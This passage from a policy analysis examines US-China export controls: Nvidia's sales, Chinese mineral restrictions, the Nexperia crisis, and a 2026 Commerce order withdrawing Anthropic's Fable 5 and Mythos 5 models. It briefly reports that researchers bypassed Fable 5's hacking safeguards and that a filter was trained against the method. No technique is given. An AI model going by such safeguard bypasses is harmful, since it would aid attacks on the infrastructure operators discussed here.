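Supporters of the controls reply that Nvidia can sell the same chips to other buyers. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, told analysts in August that the company was "supply-constrained", according to Reuters' *Nvidia forecasts 70% sales growth in 2027*. Data center revenue more than doubled in a year, to $89 billion in the July quarter, so a single quarter's growth matched the low end of the forecast loss. Nvidia's $108 billion outlook for the October quarter excluded Chinese data center sales, according to Insider Monkey's *NVIDIA (NVDA) Excluded China Data Center Compute Revenue from its $108B Outlook*.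 The company then took in $115.8 billion.

In November Kress forecast revenue growth of about 75 percent for the next fiscal year and cited a $2.5 trillion backlog of demand, up from about $2 trillion three months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Projects 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth* (2026). That backlog is for the whole cloud industry, and she spoke just before the rule took effect. But as long as Nvidia can sell every chip it gets made, a ban on some buyers mostly changes who receives the chips. The ban would reduce Nvidia's sales if demand elsewhere fell.

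Makers of chipmaking machines have fewer alternative buyers because China accounts for so much of their sales. Applied Materials estimated in October 2025 that a new rule on subsidiaries of listed companies would cost it about $600 million in the following fiscal year, roughly 2 percent of its sales. BIS suspended the rule a month later.

Independent studies find larger effects, though they measure different things. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), Crosignani, Han and colleagues studied American companies whose Chinese customers had come under export controls. The suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5 percent on average when the controls were announced, erasing $130 billion in market value. Their revenue, employment and bank borrowing also fell, and the study found no sign that the suppliers replaced the lost customers with new ones elsewhere. The $130 billion reflects the losses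 investors expected. Most of the data predate the AI boom, and chips were harder to sell to other customers then than they are now.

*Decoupling Risks* (2025) estimates that if American chip companies lost the entire Chinese market, their sales would fall by about $77 billion in the first year and they would cut research spending by about a quarter. The actual controls are much narrower, so these figures are closer to an upper limit. The report comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that takes money from technology companies.

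William Reinsch, who once ran the US export control office, sees lost research money as one of two dangers of controlling too much. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he describes China as both the American technology industry's best customer and its biggest threat. He is no more comfortable with selling freely, because some products will then reach hostile users, and he concludes that neither side of the debate has a good answer. For infrastructure, though, lost revenue matters little, because a smaller research budget at Nvidia would not make a water utility easier to break into.

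### Minerals

China's retaliation can reach infrastructure more directly. Its government has repeatedly restricted exports of minerals within days of an American or allied measure:

| Date | Chinese measure | What came just before |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Licenses for gallium and germanium | Dutch rules on lithography machines |
| December 2024 | Ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | American controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking machines |
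| April 2025 | Licenses for seven rare earths and the magnets made with them | New American tariffs |
| October 2025 | Licenses for five more rare earths and for foreign goods containing Chinese ones | The American rule on subsidiaries of listed companies |

China's October 2025 measure copied the American foreign direct product rule. A company outside China would have needed a Chinese license to export some products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value.

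China can do this because it refines most of the world's supply. The International Energy Agency (2025) found that China was the leading refiner of 19 of the 20 strategic minerals it studied, with an average share of about 70 percent. Its share is about 90 percent for rare earths and close to 100 percent for gallium.

The minerals are cheap and the quantities small, so the direct cost is modest. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete halt in Chinese gallium and germanium exports would reduce American output by about $3.4 billion, or about 0.01 percent of the economy. But a shortage can still stop expensive production. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week in May 2025 because it had run out of rare earth magnets.

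Some of the same materials go into critical systems. Manufacturers use gallium in the amplifiers of mobile base stations and germanium in optical fiber, and many wind turbines need rare earth magnets. So when a government tells phone companies to replace Huawei antennas, it increases demand for equipment made with materials China can withhold.

Defenders of the controls argue that China might restrict mineral exports whatever Washington did. It reportedly cut off rare earths to Japan in 2010, long before any chip controls, over a collision between a fishing boat and patrol ships. It imposed the April 2025 restrictions in response to tariffs, not chip controls. Defenders add that Chinese controls, like American ones, can be evaded. After the 2024 ban, US antimony imports from Thailand and Mexico rose sharply. Each cutoff also gives other countries a reason to build their own refineries. In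 July 2025, the US Defense Department bought a stake in the rare earth miner MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price.

The last answer is the strongest over a decade but the weakest now, because new mines and refineries take years to build. A trade truce pauses China's restrictions only until 10 January 2027. BIS issued its rule on rented chips seven weeks before that date, so China could respond by letting the pause expire.

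### Nexperia

The clearest example of an economic security measure that backfired, at least at first, comes from the Netherlands. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes diodes, transistors and other simple chips that sell for a few cents each. A car contains hundreds of them. Nexperia was owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, which the United States had put on the Entity List in December 2024.

On 29 September 2025, BIS published its rule extending Entity List restrictions to majority-owned subsidiaries, which would cover Nexperia. The next day the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law on the supply of goods in emergencies to take the power to block or reverse decisions at Nexperia, saying that its management might move technology and production out of Europe. A week later an Amsterdam court suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, the founder of Wingtech,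 and transferred control of nearly all of Nexperia's shares to an administrator.

The timing made it look as if the Dutch had acted under American pressure. Karremans denied any pressure, but court records showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to escape the restrictions.

China responded on 4 October by banning exports of Nexperia's products. Nexperia made most of its silicon wafers in Germany and Britain, but it sent about 70 percent of its chips to a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, for cutting and packaging. The Dutch minister could control the company's decisions in Nijmegen but not shipments from Dongguan. Later in the month, Nexperia's European management stopped sending wafers to the plant, saying the plant had not paid.

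Carmakers had a few weeks' stock of chips. Honda halted a plant in Mexico, cut production in the United States and Canada, and later put the cost of the shortage at about 150 billion yen ($1 billion). European suppliers such as Bosch reduced some workers' hours. After Presidents Trump and Xi met on 30 October, China agreed to exempt chips for civilian use, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. The dispute between Nexperia's Dutch and Chinese operations continued. In February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered an investigation of the company and kept Zhang suspended.

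The Dutch measure dealt with the risk from a foreign owner but exposed Europe to a loss of supply. Karremans has said he would make the same decision again. He can argue that the dependence on Dongguan already existed, and that China could have used it later, in a worse crisis. But a government that knew where Nexperia packaged its chips could have asked carmakers to build up stocks first. A power company that relied on one Chinese plant for such cheap parts would face the same problem.

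### Controls as bargaining items

The meeting that ended most of the Nexperia crisis also made the subsidiaries rule part of a trade deal. In Busan, South Korea, the United States agreed to suspend the rule for a year, and China agreed to suspend its October restrictions on rare earths, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months*.

BIS's 50% rule extends restrictions to any foreign company in which listed companies together hold at least 50 percent. Without it, a listed company can buy controlled goods through a separate company that it owns. Two listed owners with 30 and 20 percent are enough to trigger the rule, as National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains, but control with less than 50 percent ownership is not.

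In September 2026 the two governments extended the truce, and BIS has since moved the rule's start from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. BIS has not said whether it will change the rule before then, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The suspension matters little for AI chips, because BIS already requires a license to sell them to any company with a Chinese parent. It matters more for machines, parts and materials that only the Entity List restricts.

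Other security measures have also been tied to trade talks with China. In May 2025 BIS required licenses for sales of chip design software to China, and it dropped the requirement in July after China agreed to release more rare earths. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip in China again to the talks on magnets. The truce also led the Commerce Department to shelve the ban on Chinese data center equipment described earlier.

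Such trades have a reasonable defense. The subsidiaries rule had been in force for only six weeks when BIS suspended it, and the United States regained a supply of minerals that its factories needed. A control that did not hurt China would give the United States no leverage in a negotiation. The truce has not stopped new measures either, since BIS restricted rented chips while it was in effect.

Using the controls as a bargaining chip weakens the argument for them. American officials tell allies that chip technology in Chinese hands threatens their security, and then offer to relax a restriction in return for magnets. An ally that adopts the same restriction risks Chinese retaliation but has no seat at the talks where Washington may give the restriction up. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that these changes make planning difficult for the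 Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan, whose companies are most involved in the supply chain. It calls the combination of a president who loosens controls and a Congress that tightens them "the worst of both worlds". The Dutch government has a further reason for caution because a rule that Washington suspended within weeks helped to start the Nexperia crisis in Dutch industry.

### The order of 12 June 2026

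Allied governments mainly worried about losing American chips until June 2026, when they lost access to American models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and blocked most requests connected with hacking. Mythos 5 blocked far less and went only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, a program in which organizations use Anthropic's models to find and repair software flaws.

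At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order required a license even for Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans.

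Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power, had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the method made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. But Anthropic, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), called the method a narrow bypass that had turned up a few minor flaws, all of them already known.

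Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company later tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and that all eight could produce the same demonstration of an attack. If so, hackers could get elsewhere whatever the order denied them. Anthropic ran the test itself and has a great deal to lose, but the government has published no evidence against the result. Officials could still argue that a small hole in the safeguards was a warning, because the safeguards restricted access to Mythos-level hacking ability. Another possible reason for the order is a single-source report, mentioned in Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent*, that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

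The order's legal basis is uncertain for the same reason as BIS's claim over rented chips. Rozenshtein notes that export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over a network. The department also relied on a provision about military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but the Harvard Law Review points out that its order covered every foreigner. No court has ruled on the question because the dispute ended first.

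According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Project Glasswing's foreign members were still waiting for Mythos 5 when the controls ended.

Anthropic in turn promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards. It also trained a filter that blocks Amazon's method in more than 99 percent of cases, but the filter interrupts legitimate programmers more often during harmless coding and debugging.

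### What defenders lost

Project Glasswing had about 200 member organizations in 15 countries by late May. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reports that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, had found more than 10,000 serious flaws since April. Mozilla alone fixed 271 in one version of Firefox.

Ten thousand flaws in about seven weeks is roughly 200 a day, so if all such work had stopped for the 18 days from the order to 1 July, members would have found about 3,700 serious flaws later. The real effect was probably much smaller because the order did not cover Anthropic's other models, some American members reportedly kept Mythos Preview, and Mythos 5 had been out for only three days. Companies also take time to repair the flaws a model finds, so many would still have had a backlog to work on.

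Defenders outside the United States lost the most, along with some inside its government. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the restrictions had reached the NSA, which helps protect government networks. Later that month, the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI would transform cyberattacks within months, but said it was also part of the defense, according to Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea compromite sisteme guvernamentale și private în câteva luni*.

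Attackers could still use stolen accounts, older models and open-weight ones. This is the strongest security criticism of the order. Critics quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without a real risk to justify it. CEPA, a think tank focused on US-European relations, reached a similar conclusion.

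The government's defenders can reply that 18 days is a short time and that the safeguards were stronger afterward. If the bypass had opened up the model's full hacking ability, withdrawing it quickly would have prevented far more harm than the delay caused. That argument supports having the power to stop a dangerous model, but not using that power without published criteria or without an exception for hospitals and power companies in friendly countries.

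### Guaranteed access or national models?

Five days after the order, G7 leaders met in Évian, France, with the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. President Emmanuel Macron warned that American companies would suffer too if Washington could switch off their products overnight. Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that democracies needed free access to advanced AI to protect their critical infrastructure, according to the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал, citing the *Financial Times*.

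Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026) reports that the leaders discussed a system of "trusted partners". Friendly governments and companies would keep access to the best American models even under future restrictions. In return, they would use the models to strengthen their cybersecurity and compete with China. It was unclear whether small companies would qualify.

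European researchers disagree about whether to rely on such promises. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe can build models to rival Fable 5. He would secure access through contracts tied to data center investments and backed by trade threats. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wants a joint European effort on the scale of Airbus, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Most European companies still put performance ahead of independence, according to a researcher quoted in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*.

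The costs support Röttger's position. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips, the usual size for training a leading model in 2026, costs $3 billion to $5 billion. It needs 130 to 180 megawatts, whereas Britain's largest public AI computer draws about five. For most countries they recommend the cheaper course of spending tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars on computers that run existing models for government agencies and infrastructure operators. Governments could also negotiate with Washington for published criteria, advance notice and exceptions for allies.

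Promises alone may not satisfy anyone. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation to satellite navigation. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but could still deny it in a crisis, and Europe spent billions on its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Chinese open-weight models, which no government can recall, are a faster way to reduce dependence on the United States. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that some countries will turn to Chinese AI for this reason. A power company that did so would avoid an American cutoff but would have to check the model for hidden weaknesses, as it would a Chinese inverter.

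A downloaded model also needs hardware to run. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, which would cost roughly $2.4 million to $4 million at the server prices mentioned earlier. Britain and Japan can buy those chips from Nvidia without a license. Malaysia and Indonesia now need permission from BIS, so their fallback if they lose access to American models also depends on the U.S. government, unless they buy from Huawei.
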